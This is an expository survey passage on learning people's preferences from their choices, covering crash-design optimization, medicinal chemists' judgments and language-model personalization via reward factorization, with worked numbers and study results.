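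Any explanation that fits the designer's choices, including the correct one, can be turned into one in which the designer has no wants and gives the same answers by reflex. This takes only a short piece of extra code that runs the original explanation to get the answers, so the reflex explanation is never much longer than the correct one. It may well be shorter, because it can leave out what the designer wants and which mistakes they make. The backward designer, who has the opposite wants and acts against them, is about as simple as the sensible one, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner.

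This part of the argument is a proof, given a programming language in which such steps are short. The claim that the correct explanation is much more complex than the reflex one is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation would have to state the size of every such bias. Simplicity still wouldn't identify the correct explanation if it were measured by running time as well as length.

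### A designer who misjudges intrusion

Assuming that less toe board intrusion is better rules out the backward designer, and people with very different values would accept that assumption. But the program doesn't learn it from the answers. The same is true of the condition in Chambers and colleagues that people choose the better option more often than not. Their theorem starts with the kind of premise that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so the two results don't contradict each other.

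More ordinary mistakes can also go undetected. Suppose a designer's real weights are 0.3 on mass, 0.2 on deceleration and 0.5 on intrusion, but the designer finds it hard to picture a toe board moving and perceives every difference in intrusion as half its true size. This designer will give the same answers as one who perceives the differences correctly and has weights of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. Both will choose Soft over Rigid, even though Rigid is better by the first designer's real weights, with a utility of 0.50 against 0.38. No further comparison of this kind will expose the error, because the answers are consistent, follow the rule that less intrusion is better, and fit a linear utility perfectly.

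How much this matters depends on what the company wants from the program. If the program only has to choose as the designer would, it can use the weights 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33 and ignore where they came from. But if it is supposed to do better than the designer, for example by warning that 26 cm of intrusion is more serious than they realize, it has to decide which of the designer's answers are mistakes.

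Other evidence can help. The company could build a full-size mock-up of the footwell and ask the designer again. If the designer now switches to Rigid, they probably misjudged the numbers before. But the program would need a reason to give the second answer more weight than the first, because the mock-up might have frightened the designer into exaggerating the danger.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The calculation behind her call would differ between the two cases. Somebody could find such a difference in a computer program by reading the code, if they knew what its variables stood for, but for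 a person they would have to examine the brain and work out what its parts represent.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. With enough data, a program might need only a few of these assumptions to work out the rest.

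Later work has tried to supply them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to build known biases into the model, such as people's tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and to learn the planner from data. One study it describes, by Chan and colleagues, found that a wrong model of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but that the errors shrink as the model gets more accurate. In another, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

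Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever completely remove ambiguity and faulty models of behavior from this kind of inference, "except possibly in very narrow domains". Comparing cars on three displayed numbers is a very narrow domain. It involves no long-term planning and leaves little room for false beliefs about the options, which rules out many of the ways people's behavior departs from their preferences. But a designer might still judge 26 cm to be less serious when reading it on a screen than when experiencing it in a crash.

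## How design software chooses its questions and how few it needs

Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the best of the four cars in the earlier table for any designer who has a linear utility and makes no mistakes. The program first asks for a choice between Light and Middle. If the designer picks Middle, only Soft could still be better, and if the designer picks Light, only Rigid could be. The second question compares the designer's pick with that remaining car.

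Suppose the designer prefers Middle to both Light and Soft. Those answers are enough to determine which car to recommend, but 44% of the possible weights still fit them, and the weight on deceleration could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.81. Determining all three weights to within 0.01 took up to 14 questions. Learning the utility function therefore takes more questions than finding the best design, and most design software only tries to find a good design.

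### Separate models of the cars and the designer

Real problems have far more than four designs, and a single crash simulation can take hours. *Bayesian optimization*, a standard method for such problems, fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next design to test. In 2022, Lin and colleagues extended the method to cases where the designer's utility function is also unknown, and called this Bayesian optimization with preference exploration.

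Their program uses two models. The outcome model predicts a car's mass, deceleration and intrusion from its five thicknesses. The designer model predicts the designer's utility for any combination of mass, deceleration and intrusion. Both are Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that assume similar inputs lead to similar results and give a best guess and a margin of error for every input.

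In their test on the car problem, the procedure went like this:

1. Test 16 cars with varied thicknesses and fit the outcome model to the results.
2. Show the designer two sets of results and ask which is better.
3. Update the designer model, choose another pair, and continue until the designer has answered 25 questions.
4. Test eight new cars, chosen for how much the best of them should improve on the best car so far, allowing for the uncertainty in both models.
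5. Refit the outcome model and go back to step 2, for three rounds in all.

By the end, the program has asked 75 questions and tested 40 cars. The designer then sees the results for every tested car and picks one.

A program could skip the outcome model and learn directly which thicknesses the designer likes. Lin and colleagues tested a method of this kind, and it did worse. Keeping the models separate also lets the program ask about results that no tested car has produced, so the designer doesn't have to wait for a simulation before each question.

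To learn from an answer, the program needs a formula for how the designer makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues use the *probit* model:

P(designer picks y₁ over y₂) = Φ( (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ) )

Here y₁ and y₂ are two sets of results, g is the designer's utility function, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and λ sets how error-prone the designer is. A designer with equal weights and a λ of 0.1 would pick Middle over Light 56% of the time and Middle over Soft 98% of the time. After each answer, the program updates the probability of every candidate utility function.

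### Two rules for choosing a question

A program that wants to learn the utility function can ask about the pair with the highest mutual information. A rule called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, calculates it like this:

BALD = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

In this formula, p is the probability that the designer picks the first option according to one candidate utility function, and the averages cover all the candidates, weighted by how likely each is. A question scores highest under this rule when the candidates' predictions are confident but conflict with each other.

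Lin and colleagues propose a different rule, the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO = average of max { g(y₁), g(y₂) }

For each pair of options, the program finds the utility of the better option under each candidate utility function and averages the results. It then asks about the pair with the highest average. Here are both scores for the first question about the four cars, assuming that the designer has a linear utility function and makes no errors, and that all weights are equally likely.

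| Pair | BALD (bits) | EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| Light or Middle? | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Soft or Rigid? | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Light or Soft? | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| Middle or Soft? | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Middle or Rigid? | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Light or Rigid? | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Both rules start with Light and Middle, but they score the comparison between Soft and Rigid very differently. That comparison would give the program a lot of information about the weights, but it scores badly on EUBO because few designers would want either car.

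EUBO contains nothing about learning, but Lin and colleagues justify it by considering a program with only one question left. After the answer, the program will recommend the design with the highest expected utility, so the best last question is the one that raises this expected utility the most. They prove that when answers are error-free, the pair with the highest EUBO score is always a best last question. If the designer makes probit errors, asking about that pair loses at most 0.43λ in expected utility compared with asking an error-free designer the best question.

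The proof covers only the top pair, and EUBO can underrate other pairs. If it asked no questions, the program would recommend Middle, with an expected utility of 0.817. Asking about Soft and Rigid would raise the expected utility of its recommendation to 0.829, because the answer also helps it choose between Light and Middle. Asking about Light and Middle directly would raise it to 0.847.

### Results with 75 comparisons

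Lin and colleagues tested the method on problems with three to nine objectives and several kinds of utility function. Their simulated designers got 10% of comparisons wrong at random, whereas the program assumed a probit model, in which errors are most common at near-ties. The tests therefore also show that the method can work when its model of the designer's mistakes is somewhat wrong.

After 75 comparisons, the two versions of the method that use EUBO had found better designs than any competitor except a program that was given the true utility function from the start. BALD came fairly close when it also chose its questions from results that the outcome model predicted were achievable. When simulated designers made probit errors instead, up to a fifth of their answers to EUBO's questions were wrong, but EUBO still did at least as well as the alternatives.

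It also mattered which pairs the program could consider. When it could ask about any combination of results within the overall range of each objective, it asked too many questions about combinations that no design could produce. Comparing cars that nobody can build can be ideal for learning weights, as the halving method showed, but it is often of little use for finding the best car.

Asking all 75 questions in one session, after the first batch of tests, worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds. Lin and colleagues estimate that answering them would take about 15 minutes, based on how quickly engineers at Meta made comparisons in their pilot studies.

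### Why part of the utility function stays unknown

A program that uses EUBO soon stops asking about most of the possible designs. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a problem in which the options lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the best is 0.5. After five random comparisons and five chosen by EUBO, the program had identified 0.5 as a good option. From then on it compared 0.5 with its rivals. This is an efficient way to check whether anything beats the current favorite, but it reveals little about how the designer would rank two poor options.

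Their version of the rule also handles questions with more than two options, and they ran it for up to 150 questions per problem. It improved faster when the simulated person chose the best of four options instead of the better of two, as you would expect, since a choice among four can reveal more information.

One test by Lin and colleagues shows what a program gains by ignoring poor options. The problem had six constraints, and designs that violated them had a utility close to zero. Comparing two such designs may help map the utility function but does little to find the best design. EUBO did much better than the other rules on this problem.

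Small errors in the weights also have little effect on the final choice when utility hardly changes near its peak, as on the quarter-circle front. Asking more questions to correct them would then improve the choice very little, even though the estimate would still be rough for someone who wanted to know the designer's weights.

In *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) assume that uncertainty about the utility function will remain. Their program asks a fixed number of questions, using EUBO to choose them from designs that can be built. It then offers a short menu instead of a single recommendation. The program selects the menu with the highest expected utility if the designer picks the best design on it, so the menu tends to include designs that suit different possible preferences. A menu of two designs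 is the same pair that EUBO would choose for the next question. The method did well on problems with up to nine objectives.

The number of comparisons needed to learn the utility function itself can depend heavily on the program's model. In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025) simulated a designer who cares twice as much about one objective as about another. Standard curve-fitting recovered this ratio approximately from 20 error-free comparisons. A Bayesian model that treated the two weights as independent at the start quickly got the average ratio right, but how closely the weights were tied to each other remained uncertain. The correlation between the model's estimates of the two weights, which would be 1 if the ratio were certain, was 0.75 after 20 comparisons and about 0.95 after 100.

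The problem is that comparisons reveal only the ratio of the weights, while the model's prior treated each weight as a separate quantity with its own typical size. A Bayesian neural network with the same kind of prior did much worse. When learning a single wavy curve, it still fit poorly after 100 comparisons, though it fit well after 2,000.

### Twelve comparisons about the car body

In October 2026, Quadt and colleagues published a method that represents the designer's preferences as a decision tree, which people can read. The tree divides designs into groups by thresholds, such as 7 cm of intrusion. At each step, the program picks the threshold that best separates the designs that won past comparisons from those that lost. It then estimates a utility for each group. To choose the next question, it uses EUBO plus a bonus for pairs within the best group, because EUBO alone would never compare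 two designs with the same estimated utility.

They tried it on the car problem with one simulated designer, who had a Chebyshev utility and answered four rounds of three questions. The resulting tree put the best cars in a group defined by three rules:

- Intrusion is below 7 cm.
- Deceleration is below 8.33.
- The car weighs at least 1,676.34 kg.

The search ended with a set of cars weighing between 1,676.4 and 1,679.9 kg, a span about a tenth as wide as the one between Light and Rigid. The designer's favorite car was in the middle of this set. None of the four cars in our table is in the set, but by the DESDEO formulas, a car with thicknesses of 1, 3, 1, 1.3 and 3 mm is. It weighs 1,677.6 kg, scores 7.71 on deceleration and lets the toe board intrude by 6.7 cm.

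Intrusion was the first threshold in the tree, and Quadt and colleagues conclude that it was the main driver of the designer's choices. That is reasonable, but the order of the thresholds also depends on which pairs the program happened to present. The tree doesn't estimate the designer's weights.

The rule about the car's weight shows how a program can find the right region without learning the right utility function. Read literally, the rule means that the designer prefers heavier cars, but this designer wants a light one. Quadt and colleagues explain that among efficient cars, heavier ones have lower deceleration or less intrusion. The tree learned this pattern because the method doesn't require it to treat less weight as better.

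The mistake does no harm during the search, because the program removes cars that are worse on every objective before it uses the tree. But suppose a new alloy allowed a 1,670 kg car with the same crash results as the one above. The tree would rank the new car lower, although the designer would clearly prefer it, or at least not mind the lower weight.

### Results for two to five objectives

In their main tests, Quadt and colleagues asked four questions per objective, so 8 for two objectives and 20 for five. They tested no more than five objectives because earlier research suggests that people can't reliably compare whole designs on more. They compared their method with an older one that uses a different kind of decision tree, and with one that uses a Gaussian process.

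With two objectives, the new method found a better top design than the older tree in all 25 test cases and was roughly level with the Gaussian process. With five objectives, its top design was significantly better than the older tree's in 72 of 80 cases and significantly better than the Gaussian process's in 52. However, the average quality of its final designs was often worse, and the Gaussian process did better on that measure in 55 of the 80 five-objective cases.

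The next table compares each method with an ordinary search that asks the designer no questions. The figures are the typical change in the penalty used to measure quality, which the simulated designers want to keep low.

| Method | Average design, 4 objectives | Best design, 4 objectives | Average design, 5 objectives | Best design, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tree | 41% lower | 7% higher | 34% lower | 22% higher |
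| Gaussian process | 48% lower | 76% higher | 53% lower | 109% higher |
| Older tree | 43% lower | 131% higher | 43% lower | 184% higher |

All three methods gave the designer a better set of cars on average, but each also lost some of the best ones. An ordinary search covers the whole front, so it nearly always includes something close to the designer's favorite, although the designer has to find it. The three methods narrow the search after a few answers, and if they choose slightly the wrong region, they exclude the favorite. The new tree loses less because it keeps a wider region. This suggests that with four or five objectives, 16 or 20 comparisons are enough to find the right region, but often not the best design in it.

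The new tree did poorly on two families of test problems where the front is close to a single curve through a space with many objectives. Each of its thresholds involves only one objective, so it can only mark out box-shaped regions, which fit a curve badly. Moderate random noise in the designer's answers did little to worsen the results of any of the three methods.

### Using what the program already knows

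A program should need fewer questions if it assumes from the start that improving any objective never makes a design worse, because it doesn't have to learn this from the answers. Wang and colleagues build in this assumption with neural networks whose connections all have positive weights, so that a higher score on any objective can only raise the predicted utility. They train eight such networks on the same answers from different starting points, and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.

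Their program asks for 10 or 20 comparisons at the start, depending on the problem, and one more after each new experiment, for a total of 45 in an example with 25 experiments. They tested it on six problems with two to nine objectives, including the car. It beat the Gaussian process method of Lin and colleagues in these tests. Its results got worse without the assumption that utility rises as scores improve. A simple linear model did slightly better than the program when the simulated designer's utility was linear.

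Wang and colleagues allow questions only about designs that the program has already tested, because they worry that people will be disappointed to learn that an option they chose doesn't exist. This restriction made the Gaussian process method less effective, but lifting it did not close the gap. They also note that in the car problem, the best design has every thickness at one of its limits. This makes it easier to find than one would expect from the number of variables, so good results on the car may not carry over to other engineering problems.

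### When a comparison is about the design

A comparison can also provide information about the designs instead of the person. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026), the program knows the utility function from the start but not how well each design performs. It can run an expensive test or ask an expert which of two untested designs would perform better. An experienced engineer might judge from the thicknesses alone that one car would crash more gently than another, without being able to predict either car's deceleration.

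In tests with one or two objectives and a simulated expert, the program had a budget of 150 units. Each test used 5 units and each comparison used 1. On a problem with six design variables, the program used 30% of the budget on comparisons and the rest on tests, which came to about 45 comparisons and 21 tests. Its final design reached 98.6% of the best possible utility on average. Comparisons accounted for about 95% of the units used in the first quarter of the budget and 4% in the last, when the search required more precise information than a yes or no could give. When a comparison used twice as many units as a test, the program didn't request any comparisons.

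A program that treats the utility function as known could show the expert the same question as in preference exploration, but it would treat the answer as evidence about the designs. If the expert privately gives intrusion more weight than the function does, the answers would distort the program's estimates of how the cars perform, and the program would learn nothing about the expert's priorities.

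### Most of these designers are simulated

Lin, Quadt, Wang, Haltia and their colleagues ran their tests on simulated designers, which were computer programs with fixed utility functions. These programs don't get tired, change their minds halfway through or overlook a number on the screen. The question counts therefore show how many answers are enough when a person behaves as the simulation assumes. Quadt and colleagues list experiments with real decision-makers as future work, including tests of whether people find the trees useful.

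*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method closer to practical use. It is designed for problems such as planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, where clinicians often think in targets and limits. A clinician might aim for the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumor, accept no less than 90%, and keep the dose to the bladder under a strict maximum. In each round, the program shows a few treatment plans, and the user responds by moving one target or limit. The program treats the plans closest to the new value as the ones that interest the user most, and uses this to update its estimate of the user's priorities.

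The researchers tried the method on treatment plans for three real patients, and in a separate study people used it to choose AI-generated images for the covers of educational magazines. They report that the method helped people decide more efficiently and confidently. In each round, the user chooses which limit to move and how far to move it, so one round can give the program more information than the single bit from a pairwise comparison.

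## What the choices of real people have revealed, singly and pooled

Medicinal chemists design molecules that might become drugs. A project team can make and test only a few of the molecules it thinks of, so someone must choose which to pursue. Two studies recorded thousands of these choices. Unlike studies of simulated designers, these show how consistent real experts are and how much they differ from each other.

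### More than 5,000 comparisons at Novartis

In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to compare pairs of molecules over several months. The chemists had to imagine an early search for an oral drug and say which molecule they would follow up. The researchers kept the question vague so that people would answer quickly and by instinct.

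Two trial rounds came first, with 9 chemists and then 14. Everyone in a round answered the same 220 questions, 20 of which repeated earlier pairs. Agreement was measured by *kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chemists agreed with their own earlier answers at a kappa of 0.60 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. Their agreement with each other was lower, at 0.40 and 0.32.

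If both answers to a question are equally common, a kappa of 0.60 means giving the same answer to 80% of repeated questions. Someone who errs independently on 11% of questions would do exactly that. This is close to the one in ten that Lin and colleagues found among engineers at Meta, and if the errors are spread evenly, it limits each answer to about half a bit. (Choung and colleagues also list the share of repeated answers that matched for each chemist, from 79% to 100%. Those percentages fit the kappas beside them only if chance agreement was 75%, which is odd for a question with two options.)

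By the same conversion, two different chemists gave the same answer to about 70% of questions in the first round and 66% in the second. If they had the same preferences and differed only through random errors, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. They agreed with each other less often, which implies that any two chemists really preferred different molecules in a sixth to a quarter of the pairs.

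The main study set these differences aside. It showed each pair to only one chemist and treated the answers of all 35 as if they came from one person. A neural network gave every molecule a score and predicted each choice from the difference between the two molecules' scores, using a logistic formula like the one in earlier sections. After every 1,000 answers, the program chose new pairs for which its estimate of that difference was most uncertain.

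Choung and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with 1,000 comparisons to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising. For the car, 14 answers were enough to fix three weights, but the program was given the three objectives that mattered. The network at Novartis started with 2,048 counts of chemical substructures and a list of standard measurements, and had to learn from the answers which of these mattered to the chemists.

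Disagreement between chemists also limits how accurate a pooled model can be. A program that isn't given the chemist's identity can do no better than always predict the majority's choice. If agreement between chemists is κ, that prediction is right in at most (1 + √κ)/2 of cases, or about 80% here, however much data the program has.

### What the pooled score captured

The learned score correlated below 0.4 with every standard measure the researchers tried. The closest was QED, a common formula for how drug-like a molecule is. Choung and colleagues conclude that the chemists' choices contain knowledge that is missing from existing formulas. That is plausible, but they compared the score with only one measure at a time, and a combination of several might explain much more. Random errors in the score would also have lowered every correlation.

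Other results suggest that the score did capture some of chemists' taste. It rated molecules worse if they had long carbon chains or other features that chemists usually avoid, and better if they had ring structures common in existing drugs. It also flagged unattractive molecules that Novartis's rule-based filters had missed. It was better than QED at distinguishing approved drugs from molecules that a computer had assembled systematically. Part of that advantage arose because the approved drugs were larger, and QED also did well when the researchers compared only smaller molecules.

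The researchers had a program design new molecules to get the best possible score, but they had to stop it near the edge of the range seen in the data. Beyond that point, it produced strange or chemically invalid molecules. These were unlike any the chemists had compared, so their scores were guesses.

The score now replaces chemists' judgment in some work. Novartis uses it to filter large sets of molecules that nobody has time to examine. *E-GuARD* (2025) describes a method for detecting compounds that interfere with laboratory tests, and the method uses the score as the "expert" that picks computer-generated molecules for training.

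### How 19 chemists each made their choices

A pooled score can't show what any one chemist wants. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, built separate models for 19 chemists. Each chemist looked through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules used as starting points for drugs, and selected the ones they would be willing to develop.

The researchers then used two kinds of statistical model to find which properties best predicted each chemist's selections. One or two types of property were enough for almost everyone. The first kind of model used two properties for 16 of the 19 chemists, and the second used one or two for 18. Tests on simulated choices confirmed that the approach could detect at least four.

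One chemist mainly wanted larger fragments, and another wanted fragments with little polar surface. Others followed more complicated rules. Chemist 1 liked fragments with both a hydroxyl group and a tertiary amine, but not if they also contained a certain kind of ring atom. This chemist generally disliked fragments with that kind of atom, unless they also had a carboxylic acid. Preferences like these break the independence condition for an additive utility, because the value of one feature depends on which others are present. A program that gave each feature a fixed weight would misrepresent this chemist's preferences.

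Chemists often relied on the same property but wanted different things from it. The arrangement of rings was the best single predictor of choices for eight of the 19 chemists. But chemist 10 favored one or two separate rings and disliked some three-ring structures, while chemist 16 had the opposite preferences. At least three-quarters of the group agreed on only 8% of the fragments, and they rejected most of those.

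The chemists also accepted very different shares of the fragments, from 7% to 97%. Someone who accepts 97% reveals at most 0.19 bits per decision, while someone who accepts 45%, the average, can reveal almost a full bit. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the chemist can't accept both molecules.

The chemists reported using about eight criteria on average, but the criteria they named had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted their choices in the models. The chemist who favored larger fragments did not mention size.

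Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that chemists are often unaware of the main influences on their selections. Their data support a slightly weaker conclusion, because a property can predict choices merely by varying with the real reason, just as the mass of a steel car varies with its cost. A chemist may also have a criterion that rarely applies, such as avoiding an unusual toxic group, and including it would barely improve a model's predictions. Still, a program that relied on the criteria these chemists reported would have predicted their choices badly, which is a good reason to learn from choices.

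### Can knowledge of chemistry replace the questions?

A program that knows chemistry well can still fail to predict chemists' preferences, which suggests that the preferences don't follow from chemistry alone. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 of the Novartis comparisons and asked which molecule they preferred, in the same imagined setting. The models' answers were often no closer to the chemists' than random guesses would have been. Yet on a broad set of chemistry questions, the best of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best of 19 human experts.

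Those models contained a lot of knowledge about chemistry but little about what these chemists would choose. The test was hard, though, partly because the chemists disagreed with one another, which put a perfect score out of reach. The models also received each molecule as a line of text, and after the first 1,000 answers the Novartis program had deliberately picked pairs whose outcome was uncertain. More importantly, the models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger.

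A newer test, reported in *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), provides only indirect evidence on this question. Four medicinal chemists answered 28 questions about molecules without knowing where the molecules came from. In 12 questions, they saw an AI agent's proposal beside a similar real compound and had to identify the AI's. None did clearly better than chance. In another 11, they chose the candidate they thought best for a stated goal, and they did not favor real compounds over those from the agent or an older design program.

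With only 48 answers about the source, the test would probably have missed a chemist's ability to identify it correctly 60% of the time. But the result suggests that AI agents can now propose molecules that look normal to an expert. Predicting which of two normal-looking molecules a particular chemist would pick is a different task, and chemists 10 and 16 would often make opposite choices.

### Two ways to pool people's answers

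The simplest way to pool answers is to average them. In *Harnessing medicinal chemical intuition from collective intelligence*, Gkeka, Llompart and colleagues (2024) averaged the judgments of 92 researchers at the drug company Sanofi on properties of molecules, such as how the body would absorb them. The combined judgments were significantly better than individual ones, and beat an AI model on every property except one. These questions have right answers, so averaging can cancel out individual mistakes.

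Averaging people's preferences can cancel them out. If half of a group of chemists likes fused rings and the other half dislikes them just as strongly, the average shows no preference, even though every chemist in the group cares about rings more than any other feature.

The alternative is to use other people's answers to learn how preferences vary. Suppose a car company has records of many earlier designers, who all gave the two crash objectives equal weight and differed only in the weight they put on mass, from 0.1 to 0.8. Each designer's weights are then a mixture of two sets, one of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the other of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the program assumes that a new designer fits this pattern, it has to find only the weight on mass. It then needs six error-free answers to estimate all the weights to within 0.01, compared with 13 or 14 without the records.

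The saving grows with the number of objectives. With ten objectives, halving takes 72 questions, or 14 if everyone's weights are mixtures of three known components. More generally, if earlier data narrow the possible weights to a fraction f of what they were, the program needs about log₂(1/f) fewer error-free answers, so narrowing them to a sixteenth saves four.

The program can't learn the exact weights of a designer who doesn't fit the pattern. For example, if a designer's weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the nearest mixture is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the program's estimate will be at least 0.42 away from the true weights, however many questions it asks.

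A more cautious program would allow for unusual designers but treat them as rare. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a designer is of some unusual type, and the designer answers questions that usual and unusual designers would answer differently. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer typical of the unusual type multiplies the odds of that type by nine. After three such answers, the probability that the designer is unusual is still below 50%. After the fourth, it is 87%. If the program had started by treating both types as equally likely, one such answer would have raised the probability to 90%.

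### Learning the components from data

In the car example, the components were mixtures of objectives that the program already knew. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn them from choices. Their "designs" are a language model's responses to users' requests, and they write each person's utility as

u(y) = λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(y)

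Here y is a response, the φ's are J components that all users share, and the λ's are one user's weights. A weight can be negative if the user dislikes what its component measures. This is a linear utility function whose objectives the program has to learn.

The method works as follows:

1. Many users compare the same pairs of responses. The program puts their choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
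2. Singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that roughly reproduce every row when mixed in the right proportions.
3. Starting from these patterns, the program trains a neural network for the components, together with the users' weights, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the training stable.

The network can then score responses that nobody has compared. On one dataset, using more than six components added little when each user gave 40 answers.

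For a new user, the components stay fixed and the program estimates only the J weights. It looks for the mixture of components that the earlier answers reveal least about. A language model then writes two responses that differ as much as possible along that mixture, much as the halving method constructs cars to make a particular cut. Shenfeld and colleagues say that 10 to 20 answers are enough. In their tests, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers as the shared components.

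### A test with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The program used the first 15 answers to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

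The components were learned from 84 imaginary users simulated by a language model, each with two traits, such as liking long answers or formal ones. They still helped real volunteers, which suggests that the language model already captured fairly well how people's tastes differ.

However, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization, because the adapted responses might have included changes that almost everyone would like. The study could have separated the two explanations by comparing them with responses adapted to another volunteer's weights, but it didn't.

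Another of their experiments gave a result similar to what Kutchukian and colleagues found about chemists' own accounts. It used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries compared responses from language models. Participants also wrote instructions for how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary responses 62% of the time, while responses adapted to just five choices beat ordinary responses 77% of the time. But language models supplied many of the choices and judged the results, so this is weak evidence about what the participants would have preferred.

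### Allowing for uncertainty about a new user

A few answers can give a misleading picture of someone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each user by a range of possible preferences instead of a single set of weights. Each answer gives an estimate with its own margin of error, and the method averages these estimates, giving the more certain ones more influence. It then compares the result with several shared types of preference and sets the user's weight on each type by how close that type is to the result.

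The program makes less confident predictions when it has less information about a user. A user with three consistent answers gets a much wider range than one with 19. Between two users with ten answers each, the one with more varied tastes gets the wider range.

Pooling can also go wrong when a program fits a new person's weights too closely to a few answers. The program can then do worse than one that ignores individual differences. On PersonalLLM, a dataset where researchers can set how much users differ, a single utility function for everyone correctly predicted 90.5% of new users' choices in the most diverse setting. Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted only 81.1%, although it did very well for users in its training data. Lee and colleagues' method predicted 95.1%.

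On PRISM, where the choices came from people, the gain was small. Lee and colleagues' method predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for the single utility function. Its lead over the next-best personalized method was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when a user had given only one answer.

### How much of the gain is personal?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. After training, they set every personal part to zero and checked whether the predictions got worse.

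On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, removing the personal parts from 200 users' models changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It made no difference even for users who had made at least 250 comparisons. For new users, adding a personal part to the shared part never improved accuracy, and with only five answers it lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. The personal parts had no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

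To check that the method could detect personal preferences, the researchers created artificial users with opposing tastes. A user's own weights predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights for everyone. The method also recovered opposing preferences that the researchers planted in the PRISM data. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying language model doesn't represent in a suitable form.

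This finding is compatible with the small gain that Lee and colleagues report. They compared two separately trained models, so some of the gain may come from better training rather than from knowing each user. Eldagla and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing the same model with and without its personal part. So far, there is good evidence that shared components help predict real people's choices, but only weak evidence that a few answers from one person then add much about that person.

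Earlier results may have looked better because of a formatting mistake. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for a related method, LoRe, put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response, so a model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. With this corrected, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

The components are also hard to interpret. Suppose a user's utility is 2 × formality + 1 × brevity. We could equally write it as 1.5 × (formality + brevity) + 0.5 × (formality − brevity). Both versions give the same predictions for every user, though their components and weights differ. Even unlimited choices therefore can't identify the components, but only the utilities that result from mixing them.

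Naming a component is unreliable too. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of six concepts, then used each model's examples to find a direction for each concept in a model's internal representation. The two directions for repetition were about 104 degrees apart, so a component could seem to reward repetition when measured with one set of examples and penalize it when measured with the other.

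### The information that other people supply

Ten answers from a new user carry at most ten bits, with or without pooling. With pooling, they determine the user's utility function more precisely because the components already exclude most of the utility functions a person could conceivably have. That information came from other people's choices or, in the test with 28 volunteers, from a language model's imitation of people.

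In Eldagla and colleagues' main setup, the shared part has eight components of 4,096 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers in total, while each new user adds only eight. Before a new user had answered anything, the shared part predicted the choices of people outside its training data 2.9 percentage points better than the pretrained model it started from. A system that comes with such components therefore has a human model before it asks its first question, which matters for the safety proposal.

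Even the car problem included some of this help. The 14 questions were enough because engineers, who knew what people want from a car, had already chosen mass, deceleration and intrusion as the objectives and decided that less of each is better. Without such a list, the program would be closer to the position of the network at Novartis, which was still improving after 5,000 answers.

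## Whether knowing a design utility means knowing human goals

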